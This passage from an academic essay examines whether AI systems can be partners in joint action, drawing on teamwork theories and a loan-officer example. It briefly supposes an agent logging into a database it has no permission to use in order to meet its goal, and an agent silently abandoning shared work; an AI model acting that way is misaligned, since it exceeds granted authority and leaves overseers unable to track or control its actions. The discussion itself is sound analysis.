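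A loan officer would want this behavior, but it depends on how the goal is worded. If the lender had written only "decide by Friday", old records would not make the goal impossible, and the agent would have no duty to message the officer. The duty to report also covers only what a member has noticed. In the original example, the system had no evidence that its scores for seasonal businesses were too low.

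The officer had noticed, or at least had heard enough in the interviews to doubt the scores. An officer with a joint commitment to sound decisions would have corrected the refusals or reported that there wasn't enough time to decide well. But the lender required written reasons only when the officer changed a recommendation, so when the officer let a refusal stand, there was no record of why. By the specification, the officer and the paperwork were at fault as well as the machine.

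### Teams of software pilots

In the mid-1990s, Milind Tambe at the University of Southern California was building software pilots for attack helicopters in a military training simulator, where they flew in companies of up to eight. At first he gave them coordination plans written specifically for that job. These worked with two or three pilots and few enemies, but failed as the missions became more complex. In one run, a scout flew ahead and crashed into a hillside, leaving the rest of the company waiting indefinitely for its report. In another, the commander ended a fight early and flew home alone. In a third, every helicopter ran out of ammunition, but the software pilots still failed to infer that their mission was over.

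Tambe first tried to fix each failure with another special plan, but new failures kept appearing. So he built a general model of teamwork called STEAM, with about 300 rules that do not mention helicopters. Its pilots represent "engage the enemy" as a team activity and "hide behind the hill" as an individual one. To start a team activity, one member sends a request and every other member must confirm or refuse. A single refusal prevents the joint commitment. If a message gets lost, the sender must resend it. Under these rules, the commander who broke off the fight would have had to tell the company.

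Tambe used the same model, STEAM, for transport helicopters with escorts and for a simulated soccer team. This supports the engineers' claim that teamwork is a separate skill that a designer can specify once and reuse. However, all the members were programs that followed STEAM's rules, and a human team member, such as a loan officer, is not programmed to follow them.

Sending messages takes time and sometimes involves risk. According to *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011), an earlier system by Nick Jennings had agents report that the joint goal was achieved as soon as they believed it was, while STEAM weighs whether a message is worth sending. *Cooperative Information Sharing to Improve Distributed Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2011) argues that in large, widely spread systems, the messages needed for joint belief are likely to slow the work down. The delay is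 less of a problem for one officer and one agent than for a thousand agents, but an officer with a full day of interviews still cannot acknowledge every message.

### Partial plans and help

The agent in the lending example had no duty to mention the old records while the goal was still achievable. A good colleague probably would have mentioned them, since the officer could have asked the applicant about the debt. Grosz and Kraus's SharedPlans theory, in *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (1996), covers this kind of help better.

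Their main example is two people, Kate and Dan, who agree to make dinner. Kate will make an appetizer, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make dessert together. Kate has settled on mushroom puffs but has not yet chosen a recipe. Neither needs to know all the details of the other's dish, but they can't both use the same pan at the same time. For a collaborative plan, Grosz and Kraus require that:

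- the members mutually believe in a recipe for the whole task, which may still be incomplete;
- each intends that the group perform the task;
- each intends that the others succeed in their parts;
- the members have plans for the parts, alone or in subgroups, and these may be incomplete too.

The theory therefore distinguishes intending *to* do something from intending *that* something be the case. Dan intends *to* make the lasagna, which commits him to working out how and then doing it. He intends *that* Kate be able to make the appetizer, which gives him a reason to consider actions that would help her but does not commit him to any particular one. If he notices that she will need the pan he is about to use, he has a reason to tell her or use another. An AI agent that intended, in this sense, that the officer conduct a useful interview would have a reason to mention the doubtful debt before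 the interview, even though the fresh records were on their way.

SharedPlans give members more freedom to leave than joint persistent goals do. A member may drop out for various reasons, and whether it explains itself depends on its other intentions, such as wanting the others to work with it again. Grosz and Kraus observe that some people explain and others don't, and add: "We can design computer agents to exhibit either behavior." A lender should decide which behavior it wants before buying the software. An agent that can leave silently is more flexible, but the loan officer then has to check whether it is still working on the file.

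Grosz and Kraus claim that agents who meet their specification also satisfy Bratman's conditions for shared cooperative activity, including sub-plans that mesh. Their theory uses only individual intentions and beliefs, including mutual beliefs. They avoid positing a group mental state partly because it would seem to require that agents who might work together also be designed together. This matters for mixed groups because their human members are not designed.

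### What people need from an automated partner

The theories so far describe members in the abstract. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"*, start from people at work, such as pilots and soldiers, and ask what a machine would need to join them. In their account, joint activity begins with a Basic Compact, an often unspoken agreement to work together, put some short-term aims of one's own aside, and signal before dropping out. People keep renewing this agreement as they work, for example by taking turns in a conversation and repairing misunderstandings. They must also be able to predict each other, influence each other's actions, and maintain "common ground", the knowledge and assumptions they share.

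From this, Klein and colleagues derive ten requirements. The applications to lending in the table are illustrations added here.

| A team player must be able to | What this could mean for the lender's AI agent |
|---|---|
| Enter into a Basic Compact | It works towards the lender's goal in its assigned role, and gives notice when it can't do its part |
| Model the others' intentions and actions | It detects that the officer has fallen behind and is accepting recommendations without reading the files |
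| Be predictable and predict others | The officer can foresee how it will treat a business with seasonal income |
| Take direction | It leaves out an old record when the officer tells it to |
| Make its status and intentions obvious | The file shows which records it has checked and what it will do next |
| Interpret signals | It treats a long pause over a file as a possible sign of doubt |
| Negotiate goals | If speed and accuracy conflict, it asks the officer which to put first |
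| Plan collaboratively | It offers a provisional plan that the officer can change halfway through |
| Help to manage attention | It points out the one record that matters, not forty minor gaps |
| Keep the costs of coordination down | It collects its questions and asks them together |

Some of these conflict. An agent that adapts to the officer's working style may become harder to predict, which may make the officer reluctant to adapt to the agent. More messages make an agent's status clearer but take up more attention.

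Reporting trouble is especially hard before anything has failed. Klein and colleagues describe aircraft automation that compensates for ice on a wing without telling the crew. The crew may find out only when the automation is near its limit, and then have to take over unprepared. Designers usually add an alarm with a fixed threshold, but it tends to sound too early or too late. The joint persistent goal doesn't solve this problem, because it requires team members to report when the goal has become impossible, not when it is becoming difficult.

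In 2004, Klein and colleagues thought that no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into such a compact, though they could imagine agents entering a limited form of it, as a young child or a novice does. Their requirements hold up better today than this judgment does. The judgment predates language models, which can at least converse about a plan, so it isn't good evidence about the systems of 2026.

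In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) turn such requirements into a design method. They ask designers to look for dependencies, which can be "hard" or "soft". The joint activity cannot happen without the hard ones, while the soft ones are opportunities to do it better. Traditionally, designers divide the task, give each part to whichever person or machine does it best, and have a person supervise. Johnson and colleagues object that this approach assumes people and machines don't have to do any of the parts jointly.

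The lender has a hard dependency on the system to process thousands of data points, and on the officer to talk to the applicant. A note telling the officer that seasonal income had lowered the score would have served a soft dependency. The lender could make decisions without it, which may be why nobody provided one. A designer who only divided up the tasks would have had no reason to think of it.

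Meeting one dependency often creates another. A blind person who relies on a guide dog to get around safely also needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Likewise, an officer who relies on a score also needs to know what went into it and how to correct it. The method therefore centers on letting each party observe, predict and direct the other. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, had already argued that designers need to build in observability and directability from the start.

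Johnson and colleagues illustrate the method with their results from a virtual disaster-response robotics contest, in which 26 teams competed in three tasks. The contest is a more realistic test than a paper example about making dinner, but when whole teams compete, it is hard to separate the effect of a design method from the skill of the people who used it.

### How present AI agents measure up

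An agent that keeps to a joint plan would keep pursuing the goal, report problems, stay within the agreed scope and help its partner. AI agents built on language models can partly do all four. The evidence suggests they are least reliable at noticing when they and their partner no longer understand each other.

People now store goals, specifications and past decisions in files for agents to read, so these persist easily, but they can also persist for too long. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Microsoft Research, argues that goals, plans and roles often stay on record while their significance for the work changes. Suppose the lender's managers agree in a meeting to stop using a certain credit source, and nobody updates the agent's instructions. The agent will continue with a plan that the people have abandoned because, in the terms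 of the joint persistent goal, q has become false and nobody has told the agent.

More files may not solve this. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gloaguen and colleagues, which found that files of background context made agents more expensive to run and did not generally improve their success at tasks. The evidence from Lindley and colleagues comes from two teams and their own group's experience. In one study, they followed four members of a scientific team between March and June 2026 through interviews, observed working sessions and chat records. Shared files and structured questions helped the team members understand each other as well as direct the agents. The researchers present these cases as illustrations and have not yet tested their framework.

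The evidence on reporting is less encouraging. People in conversation constantly check that they understand each other by asking, confirming and correcting. Shaikh and colleagues (2024) had language models write turns in existing dialogues and found that the models did this less often than people. They seemed to write as if common ground already existed. According to Lindley and colleagues, studies from 2025 and 2026 found that language models can fail to ask clarifying questions and do not consistently state their assumptions. They can also clear up an ambiguous word while missing a deeper disagreement about the task. For example, an agent might ask which of two applicants called Li the officer means, but not notice that the officer wants to renew a loan while the agent is preparing a new one.

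These findings about conversation show that models miss chances to send a useful message, but not that an agent would stay silent after discovering that its task was impossible. An engineer could also reply that STEAM's rules were a separate module, and that a developer could put similar rules around a language model, requiring it to ask for confirmation before starting and report before stopping. This would probably help in the situations the rules cover, but it would help less with a misunderstanding the model has not detected, because no rule would be triggered.

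The older theories also assume sincerity. Agents that follow them report success only when they are certain of it. Lou and colleagues warned that an AI agent's fluent explanations may not rest on evidence. A message that the records are up to date may not either, so the officer can rely on it only if the agent has checked them.

Grosz and Kraus allow a plan to include constraints, such as making the appetizer without a particular pan. The limits of an agent's authority are constraints of this kind. An agent that ignored them might log in to a database it has no permission to use, which would break the agreement even if it served the goal by getting the fresh records on time.

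To help someone, an agent needs some idea of what that person is trying to do. Lindley and colleagues point out that explanations usually go one way, so the person learns about the system but the system keeps no model of the person. Lou and colleagues describe newer agents that record users' preferences and infer their intentions. They warn that when a person and such an agent repeatedly adjust to each other, they may increase a disagreement instead of correcting it, but they have not tested this.

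### People's commitment to machines

A machine cannot meet the specification by itself, because a joint persistent goal requires mutual belief. Levesque and colleagues accept the awkward consequence that if one party suspects the other does not share the goal, there is no joint commitment, even if the other party thinks there is. An officer who believes the agent was built only to protect the lender's profits has no joint commitment with it to make fair decisions, however well the agent behaves.

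The specification also requires people to tell the agent when plans change and to answer when it asks. They don't seem to be very good at this. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that people gave AI models infrequent and low-quality feedback. In the lending example, an officer who silently fixes each bad score protects that day's applicants, but the agent, its developers and the other officers don't learn about the errors.

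Whether people *feel* committed to a machine partner is a separate question. Hanna and Richards (2018) studied teams of people and virtual agents (software characters). According to Lindley and colleagues' summary, richer communication was associated with a better shared understanding of the task and the team, which was associated with more trust and commitment. It is unclear whether people become committed to agents they understand or try harder to understand agents they already feel committed to. People may also feel more loyal to a talking character on a screen than to a system that produces a report with an interest rate in it.

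An officer who feels some commitment to the joint work may take the trouble to tell the agent about a change of plan, but that commitment could also make the officer reluctant to overrule a recommendation. For the engineers' purposes, the message to the agent matters more than the feeling behind it, and a lender can make such messages part of the job.

### Keeping the rules and being committed

Critics who accept all this can still object that following the rules of commitment is not the same as being committed. STEAM's pilots send the right messages because Tambe gave them rules for doing so. If he deleted one of those rules, the "commitment" would disappear without any pilot having let anyone down.

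One of the objection's two claims is that the machine has no real beliefs or goals. This is a serious problem if one reads the definitions literally, since they are about what the members believe and want. A program could send every message the definitions predict without having beliefs or goals. The account by Levesque and colleagues defines true commitment but, as they admit, provides no test for recognizing it or avoiding deception.

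The engineers can reply that they use these words for what a state does. Lindley and colleagues, for instance, say that an agent "understands" something only in the sense that it maintains certain representations and acts accordingly. Tambe, like Grosz and Kraus, treats the theories as design specifications, not as descriptions of an inner life. The officer has to judge a new human colleague's commitment in much the same way, by whether the colleague keeps to the plan and speaks up when something goes wrong. If the agent does both reliably, the officer can rely on it when making plans.

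This reply works as long as the rules cover the situation. When they don't, it may matter why the agent behaves as it does. A colleague who cares about fair lending might notice a problem with the seasonal refusals even though no procedure mentions them, while an agent that follows a reporting rule has no such reason to look. The engineers can answer that they could give the agent a broader goal, such as fair decisions, and let it work out what threatens that goal. Whether it would do so reliably in unfamiliar cases is an empirical question. The misunderstandings that language models missed in the studies are a reason for caution, but they do not show that no machine could do it.

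The other claim, that commitment involves owing something, is harder to answer. In Gilbert's account, the parties to a joint commitment are answerable to each other for keeping it. *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity* describes similar ideas in Tuomela and in Cristiano Castelfranchi, whose "social commitments" involve obligations, rights and entitlements. A designer can represent these in software. An agent could store its promise to give the officer fresh records by Thursday, give that promise priority, and log a violation if it fails. But storing a promise and logging its violation do not amount to owing the officer the records or answering for their lateness.

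The engineers can accept this. They claimed that machines can be team members in the sense that matters for the work, much of which consists of keeping to a plan, sharing news and helping out. Their claim is weakest for work like lending, where part of the job is to give a refused applicant an answer.

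## The view that machines can be limited partners

Some philosophers accept that a machine cannot owe a rejected applicant an explanation, but deny that this makes it a mere tool. They think an AI system can be a minimal agent, which pursues goals on the basis of representations but cannot be morally responsible for what it does. On this view, a minimal agent can be a partner in the work as long as people bear the responsibility. They disagree about what makes such work joint.

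### Supervised agency

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, begins with two road accidents from 2016. A Google self-driving car hit a bus in California, and Google admitted "some responsibility". A few months later, a Tesla on autopilot collided with a truck that its sensors had missed, killing the man inside the car. Tesla replied that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Nyholm thinks that before anyone can settle such cases, they need to know what kind of agency the car has. He distinguishes four levels, each of which may be limited to one domain, such as traffic:

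- **Basic agency** is pursuing a goal on the basis of representations. The philosopher Philip Pettit's example is a robot that searches a room for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket.
- **Principled agency** is doing this within rules, as a soccer player tries to score without using their hands.
- **Supervised and deferential agency** is doing this while some authority watches and can step in.
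- **Responsible agency** requires understanding criticism of what one does, and being able to defend or change it on the basis of principles.

A self-driving car reaches the third level. It follows traffic rules on the way to a destination, and a passenger or an engineer can take over, stop it or update it. It can't discuss why it drives the way it does, so it isn't a responsible agent.

Nyholm then asks whether the car acts alone. A child playing with toys while its parents watch is acting individually, because playing was the child's own idea. When a parent tells the child to rake leaves and checks on its progress, they are collaborating, even if the child does most of the raking. The car resembles the child raking leaves, since its passenger chose the destination, and engineers and lawmakers decided how safely it should drive.

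The partner who does most of the work need not be the responsible one. If an adult robs a bank with a child who holds the gun, we blame the adult, who started and is supervising the robbery. Nyholm concludes that people are normally responsible for what their machines do, and that the difficult question is which people. He also does not accept unpredictability as an excuse, since someone who knowingly uses a dangerous device that works at random is responsible for the harm it does.

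He suggests finding the responsible people by asking who supervises the machine, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it, and who understands roughly how it works. In the lending example, these questions have different answers. The officer supervised each decision and could change it, but the system followed the lender's preferences. The officer heard the evidence that the scores were wrong, but only from one applicant at a time. The developers understood the model but never met an applicant.

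*The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots*, a reply to Nyholm, focuses on cases like this, where several people are involved but not obviously collaborating. Nyholm admits these cases are hard and does not try to settle them. A lender with its own developers can at least make someone responsible for comparing the scores with what officers hear, but at a lender that buys the model from another company, perhaps nobody has that job.

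The example also shows that "supervised" is ambiguous. During the busiest hours, the officer could have changed any refusal but let them all stand. If the power to override is enough for supervision, the officer was supervising the system without really checking it. If supervision takes attention, the system was unsupervised for part of the day, and Nyholm's reason for calling the work a collaboration doesn't apply to those hours. Nyholm accepts that real responsibility gaps could arise if people lost control of a machine altogether, but an exhausted officer who can still override the system is a much more ordinary problem.

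It is also doubtful that supervision and a goal set by someone else amount to collaboration. A prisoner who breaks rocks under guard has both, but hardly seems to be collaborating with the guard. Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, accepts that current AI systems have supervised agency but denies that people who use them act together with them. As Nyholm himself notes, the child with the rake, unlike the car, can also act on its own initiative. The child may have put its toys aside to help, whereas the car had no competing desire to set aside.

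### Davidson's web and Searle's biology

Two well-known arguments would rule out even this limited agency. Strasser and Wilby, in *The AI-Stance* (2023), try to answer both.

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that people act intentionally only when a belief and a desire both explain and cause what they do. For example, someone pours from a pot because they want coffee and believe there is coffee in it. They couldn't intend to pour it without also knowing that coffee is a liquid and that liquids can be poured. Each belief therefore depends on many others, and together they must form a largely coherent web. Davidson considered the difference between having such a web and having no beliefs at all "dramatic". Strasser and Wilby assume he would have said that every existing AI system lacks beliefs, because their "thought" is too inflexible and unsystematic.

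They reply, first, that infants and animals seem to take part in joint actions without such a web. Second, if the divide were so sharp, both evolution and every child's development would have to include a sudden leap from no thought to a complete system of beliefs, but the change looks gradual and partly learned. Pacherie, whose account of shared intention builds on team reasoning, similarly warns that theories that start from human intentional action have trouble explaining simpler kinds of agency.

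These replies are good evidence that agency comes in degrees, but they don't show that machines have any. Toddlers have much more than an incomplete web of beliefs. In *Artificial interactive systems as non-social agents*, Franda and Sansò (2025) point out that young children and animals have emotions, which help them connect with others. Franda and Sansò therefore propose that AI systems can act with purpose but cannot enter real social relations.

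Language models also complicate Davidson's argument. The lending system has no beliefs about what a shop or a winter is, but a language model can answer questions about coffee, liquids and pouring more consistently than any toddler. If agency required only a web of connected claims, the model would have a better case for it than the toddler. A follower of Davidson can reply that producing sentences about coffee is not the same as having beliefs about it.

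The philosopher David Chalmers avoids this dispute by speaking of language models' "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, finds the terms useful but objects that Chalmers merely stipulates them, which greatly weakens what he can claim about the models. "Minimal agency" has the same problem unless its supporters say what a minimal agent can do.

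According to Searle's biological theory of the mind, a machine without the right biology can behave but cannot act. Strasser and Wilby reply that biology may be just one way of producing agency. In *What are we doing when we interact with LLMs?*, Strasser (2024) adds that Searle's approach doesn't explain what quality machines lack, how we could detect it, or why silicon could not have it.

Those are fair questions, but they leave open whether Searle is right. Strasser and Wilby say that once both arguments have failed, we should assume by default that some AI systems can take part in joint action. This is hasty, because rejecting Davidson's and Searle's arguments does not by itself give us a reason to think that any particular machine qualifies.

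### The AI-stance

They propose a minimal kind of joint action in which the partners can have very unequal abilities. Strasser's later version requires minimal agency and minimal coordination. To coordinate, a partner has to anticipate what the other will do next, and the two need to exchange social information. They also need some sense of commitment, but in the most minimal case only the human has it.

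On this view, a machine wouldn't have to feel bound by anything to be a limited partner. The lending system still has trouble qualifying, because it scores applicants without anticipating what the officer will do. An AI agent would be a better candidate if it noticed that the officer had not opened a file and then prepared a shorter one.

Strasser and Wilby also ask how people should think about such a partner. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three "stances", or ways of explaining and predicting things. From the physical stance, we predict what an object will do from its physical makeup. From the design stance, we expect an alarm clock to ring because it is designed to. From the intentional stance, we expect a chess computer to protect its queen because it "wants" to win and "believes" the queen is in danger.

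Strasser and Wilby argue that people who take the intentional stance credit AI systems with too much. They may come to treat a system as a full thinker, and some philosophers would then hold it morally responsible too (Dennett kept a separate stance for moral matters). People who take the design stance credit the systems with too little, because some systems act in rational patterns within their own domain. Strasser and Wilby therefore recommend an "AI-stance", which means treating a system as fully rational about means but as having no ability to reason about ends. They think this would also let people assign AI systems some moral responsibility within a limited domain.

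The part about ends describes the lending system well. An officer who took this stance would not mistake "refuse" for a considered judgment about how bad it is to turn away a good customer. The part about means is more dangerous. Strasser and Wilby say a machine may be so expert in means that people can defer to it completely, but the lending system made a mistake about means when it gave seasonal businesses low scores, because it misjudged who would repay. An officer who assumed it was fully rational about means would have had even less reason to trust the interviews.

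### General-purpose systems

The AI-stance also depends on Strasser and Wilby's claim that we can explain a system by its beliefs and desires only within the domain it was built for. Outside this domain, they argue, the intentional stance has "no grip". This is true of the lending system. It can set an interest rate for a noodle shop, but if the owner asked it whether to open a second shop, we would have nothing to predict.

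It is much less true of the general-purpose systems of 2026. The same language model can summarize the shop's bank statements, draft a letter to the owner, write code for a repayment calculator and discuss the second shop. Its developers did not build it specifically for lending, so its domain includes almost anything people can put into words. Such a model may still miss a deep misunderstanding about the task, as the Microsoft researchers reported, and an officer can't assume it will be equally good at everything. But its range is very wide, and people already work with colleagues whose abilities are uneven without needing a special stance toward them.

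Strasser and Wilby describe artificial systems as "completely silent" on ends. This is now only partly true, because a loan officer can ask a language model whether a lender should accept more defaults in order to refuse fewer good customers, and the model will compare the two aims and recommend one. They would probably reply that the model got its goals from developers and users. But people also get many of their goals from parents and employers, so the source of a goal can't be the whole difference between people and machines.

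A better test is whether a system can reconsider a goal and then act on its new conclusion. An agent that argued for fewer wrongful refusals but went on maximising profit would only have shown that it can talk about goals. Strasser and Wilby thought that real reflection on goals would require artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, and that this was unlikely to arrive soon, if ever. That forecast is now a weak foundation for the stance. A safer claim is that the lender normally has the authority to decide what its AI agent works towards, whatever the agent is able to consider.

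Strasser has since applied the view to language models. She regards conversations with them as neither tool use nor fully social. *Quasi-Sociality* (Strasser and Schwitzgebel, 2023) discusses whether future models might be "junior participants" in joint actions. Strasser now prefers a gradual scale that runs from tool use, through social interactions with machines, animals and infants, to interactions between adults. She observes that a third category between tools and people would only create two new borders, each with unclear cases. This seems to count against the AI-stance as well, since it is a separate stance between two others.

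### Four forms of interaction

In *Interacting with Machines*, Schmidt and Loidolt (2023) set a low bar for agency. They count a machine as an agent if it has some control over a situation and follows rules that it could fail to meet. A wind-up toy doesn't qualify, but an electric toy car programmed to steer differently in different circumstances does. To analyze how people and machines interact, they then ask whether the machine shares a goal with the human and whether people have fully described and anticipated the goals and tasks.

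| Form | Shared goal? | Fully anticipated by people? | Partnership | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | No | Fully or partly | Trivial | A virus scanner pauses when the user needs the computer's memory |
| Collaboration | Yes, and people define it | Yes | Weak | A healthcare robot assists people within a range that its developers programmed |
| Cooperation | Yes, and people define it | No | Weak | A rover learns its own routes on an unknown planet |
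| Social partnership | Can take any of the other forms | Can take any of the other forms | Strong | Two people act together |

The imaginary rover runs on solar power, but it takes a wavy route through the shade of a mountain and warns the scientists on Earth when they try to steer it into the sun. They let it continue and, after months of analysis, discover previously unknown energy fields that make the sunny route less efficient. Schmidt and Loidolt say that the rover helped to create new meaning, but did so "blind", because only the scientists could understand what it had found.

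Social partnership differs from the other forms in the kind of beings the partners must be, not in the answers to the two questions. Schmidt and Loidolt give several reasons to think today's machines are the wrong kind.

Schmidt and Loidolt borrow from Immanuel Kant the idea that we should never treat a person merely as a means. Partners do use and sometimes betray each other, but betrayal is possible only because each expected to matter to the other. A social partner must therefore be something that can be treated as an end in itself. They don't require Kant's full moral autonomy, which would exclude children and working animals. But they insist that the user's feelings can't give a machine this status, however much it seems like a partner.

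Schmidt and Loidolt also compare several theories of joint action. Engineers usually follow Bratman, whose conditions they can model as information about goals and plans. Schmidt and Loidolt argue that the other theories, including those of Searle and Gilbert, require conscious experience, and that each captures something essential about how people act together. A related reason is that we trust a person partly because of their good will, but only rely on a hammer. They see no good will in a machine, so they recommend that people measure its reliability instead of trusting it.

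The argument from joint action is less secure than it looks. Gilbert's theory, for example, is about what people owe each other, and Schmidt and Loidolt say only that it is hard to imagine commitment without an inner promise. They are also inconsistent. They say in their discussion of joint action that collaboration with machines involves no joint commitments, but their more detailed definition of collaboration requires them. Perhaps the definition refers to a weaker kind of commitment, like the stored promise that an engineer might build. If so, they need to say how it differs from genuine commitment, because commitment is one of the features supposed to separate weak partnership from strong.

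### The lending system as a weak partner

If the lending system shares the officer's goal, it fits best under cooperation, because it learned from data and nobody anticipated how it would treat seasonal income. This puts it in the same category as the rover, whose surprising behavior turned out to be right. The second question is only whether people foresaw what the machine would do, so it doesn't separate a discovery from a mistake.

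The scientists could tell the difference because they had months of data about the route. The lender's records left out the good customers it had turned away, so measuring the system's reliability would not have exposed the mistake. Schmidt and Loidolt acknowledge part of this problem when they say that people may have no criteria ready for judging a system whose behavior they did not anticipate.

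The first question is harder to answer. If the goal is "sound loans", the officer and the system share it. If the officer's goal is to help good businesses grow and the system's is to maximise profit, they don't share one, and their work counts only as coordination. Describing their goals more precisely can therefore change the category their work falls into, even if their decisions stay the same.

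A deeper problem is that people alone define the goal in both collaboration and cooperation. For Nyholm, this is what makes the work a collaboration. Strasser and Wilby see it as a difficulty, citing Bratman's requirement that both partners intend the end. They give the example of someone who helps to make a hollandaise sauce at gunpoint. Both cooks work towards the sauce, but they aren't collaborating. The coerced cook doesn't meet the requirement because someone is overriding their will. A machine that can't intend an end doesn't meet it either, but this may be because it has no will at all.

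People can share a goal that someone else set, as employees often do. Neither the officer nor the system chose the lender's goals, but the officer could ask what "sound" meant, argue that the lender was refusing too many good customers, and agree to the goal for reasons of their own. Schmidt and Loidolt similarly reserve truly shared intentions for agents with "individual and genuine interests" in reaching the goal.

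The lending system shares the goal only in that its work is directed to the same outcome. That is useful to the officer, who can plan around it. But the system has no stake in the goal and would lose nothing if the lender replaced it. If the managers decided to pursue growth above all else, the officer could protest or resign, while the system, once retrained, would recommend different loans. A general-purpose agent might first write a thoughtful objection. Whether it had ever accepted the old goal would depend on what it did next and on whether the lender had left it any choice.

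## The view that AI systems are instruments, not partners

"The lender uses it" is a plainer description of a system with no stake in its goal. Köhler defends this description against Nyholm's claim that a supervised machine collaborates with its supervisors. He concedes more to machines than most people who call them tools do, so his case doesn't depend on showing that they have no minds.

### What a self-driving car would have to intend

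Köhler grants that many AI systems are agents. He adopts functionalism, the theory that a state is a belief or a goal because of what causes it and what it does, whatever it is made of. By this standard, the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero is an agent, since it keeps track of the board, aims to win and chooses its moves accordingly.

Acting together takes more. Köhler says that every account of it requires a shared intention, and he considers what a machine would need under three of them:

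- On Gilbert's account, the machine would have to be able to owe its partner something. Köhler concludes that only a responsible agent can do this, because even if such obligations are not moral ones, anyone who breaks them is open to criticism.
- On Searle's account, the machine would need a we-intention. Even without Searle's biological theory of the mind, there would be no clear way to check whether a machine has one, because he treats we-intentions as primitive.
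- On Bratman's account, the machine would have to intend that *they*, the machine and the person, do something.

Köhler tests Nyholm's claim against Bratman's account because he thinks machines are more likely to satisfy it than any other account. In the test case, a passenger is riding home in a self-driving car and would take over if necessary. When the passenger gives the command, the car intends to drive to the address, and the passenger intends to use the car to get home. Neither intends that the two of them drive home, but the passenger still gets there. So a machine can act under supervision and do its job well without acting together with anyone.

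On Köhler's account, the car can intend to reach a place, but it lacks the capacity to intend a joint activity. Bratman's other conditions therefore also fail, since they are about how each partner's intention for the joint activity depends on the other's.

Köhler argues that both parties must intend a joint activity even when one takes orders from the other, as the car does. This answers a possible objection that Bratman is describing equals. Scott Shapiro has extended Bratman's account to groups with someone in charge, who intends that the subordinate adopt the orders as sub-plans, while the subordinate intends to adopt them. According to Köhler, this changes only how the plans come to mesh. A loan officer who takes orders from a manager can intend that they run a sound lending business together, but the lending system can return its scores without any such intention.

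The car example shows that supervision is not enough for acting together. Köhler also makes a stronger claim, that most AI systems are unlikely to have the missing capacity because they can do their jobs without it. This is a prediction about what developers have reason to build, and he made it in 2020, mainly with cars and weapons in mind. He leaves open whether a machine could have the right internal organisation.

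Developers now have more reason to try to build agents with shared intentions. An AI agent that spends days preparing a loan file would work better if it kept track of the officer's part and planned for both of them to finish by Friday. Grosz and Kraus wrote their SharedPlans theory to specify intentions of this kind. If an engineer built an agent with states that actually played this role, Köhler would have to accept them as intentions, because his functionalism counts any state that plays the role of an intention as an intention.

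Köhler is also wrong that every account of joint action requires a shared intention. The creatures that Butterfill and Pacherie describe push a boulder together without one. Köhler could accept this without changing much of his view, since pushing in rhythm doesn't determine who is responsible for where the boulder lands.

### Responsibility for a trained dog

Köhler still needs to explain why people answer for what a machine does. Nyholm had compared the machine to a child who holds the gun in a bank robbery while an adult supervises. Köhler agrees that the adult is to blame, but says this is because the adult uses the child as an instrument. People often use agents this way, such as when they ride horses, send dogs to find drugs or keep cats to control mice. The animals act by themselves, but their trainers and handlers are still responsible.

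Köhler carries over the rules that apply to such animals. The questions about lending are applications of them.

| | With a trained dog | With an AI system | In the lending example |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who train or design it | Train it well enough for the job, make sure users can control it, check the results and explain the risks | The same, but more strictly, because designers have more control over an AI system than trainers have over a dog | Did the developers test the scores on seasonal businesses, and did they tell the lender what they had not tested? |
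| People who use it | Learn the risks, protect bystanders and avoid treating the dog in ways that make it more dangerous | The same, and avoid modifications that increase the risk | Did the lender give its officers enough time to check the scores? |

In Köhler's view, a machine's agency makes no difference to how responsible its users are. If a dog and a machine that works partly at random each have a 5% chance of hurting a bystander, someone who uses either one imposes the same risk.

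He accepts that sometimes nobody is responsible. If the risk was low and everyone took due care, the harm was an accident, as it would be with any other instrument. A lender could not use this defense for the wrongful refusals just because its records showed nothing wrong. It could have known in advance that its records would not show such mistakes, so due care required looking for them another way. For example, it could have approved a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, then watched whether they repaid.

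The comparison with animals is awkward for anyone who denies that machines are partners. In *Tools or Teammates?* (2023), a discussion among specialists in human-AI-robot teaming, one contributor quotes a journal article according to which machines, like animals, can be teammates without being human-like or in control. A shepherd can use a dog and also work with it. So Köhler may be right about responsibility even if he is wrong about partnership, because people can be responsible for an instrument that is also, in some limited sense, a partner.

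### Partners who can answer "Why?"

An agent with the right plans might meet Köhler's requirement, but it wouldn't meet Zhang and Varshney's. In *Conceptualizing Agency* (2025), they argue that people who act together must be able to give each other reasons. They start from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's view that people acting intentionally know what they are doing, and why, without observing themselves. A man sketching a robot can say why his hand is moving. If an AI tool shades the robot's arm and a friend asks why he chose that shading, he can only say that this is how the AI did it.

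Human partners also do things that the rest of the group can't explain. A sailor hauling a rope in a storm may not know the ship's course, but the captain does, and the sailor can rely on that. Ben Laurence, a philosopher who builds on Anscombe, calls this reliance "epistemic deferment". He thinks a group acts intentionally if a suitable member knows what the group is trying to do, the others can defer to that member, and everyone's actions make sense as part of what the group is doing. Zhang and Varshney argue that nobody can properly defer to an AI system, because it has no understanding to defer to.

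Suppose a business owner asks the officer why the file gives such a low income. If a colleague called Li calculated the figure, the officer can send the owner to Li, who can explain it, listen to the objection and correct any mistake. If the system produced the figure, the officer can ask the developers, but they may not know why either.

Even a full account of the calculation might not help. Zhang and Varshney, following Selbst and Barocas, distinguish systems too complicated for people to follow from systems that people can follow but whose results don't connect to reasons that make sense to them. The officer might learn how many points a quiet February takes off the score and still see no reason to expect the owner to default.

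Zhang and Varshney, following the philosopher Sebastian Rödl, also require partners to be aware of each other's awareness of what they are doing together. Some who favor AI partners concede that machines can't meet this requirement. *From Passive Tool to Socio-cognitive Teammate* (2025) proposes AI systems as peer collaborators for learners, but accepts that they cannot achieve "mutual recognition of consciousness". It bases this on philosophical arguments, including Searle's, not on tests of particular systems.

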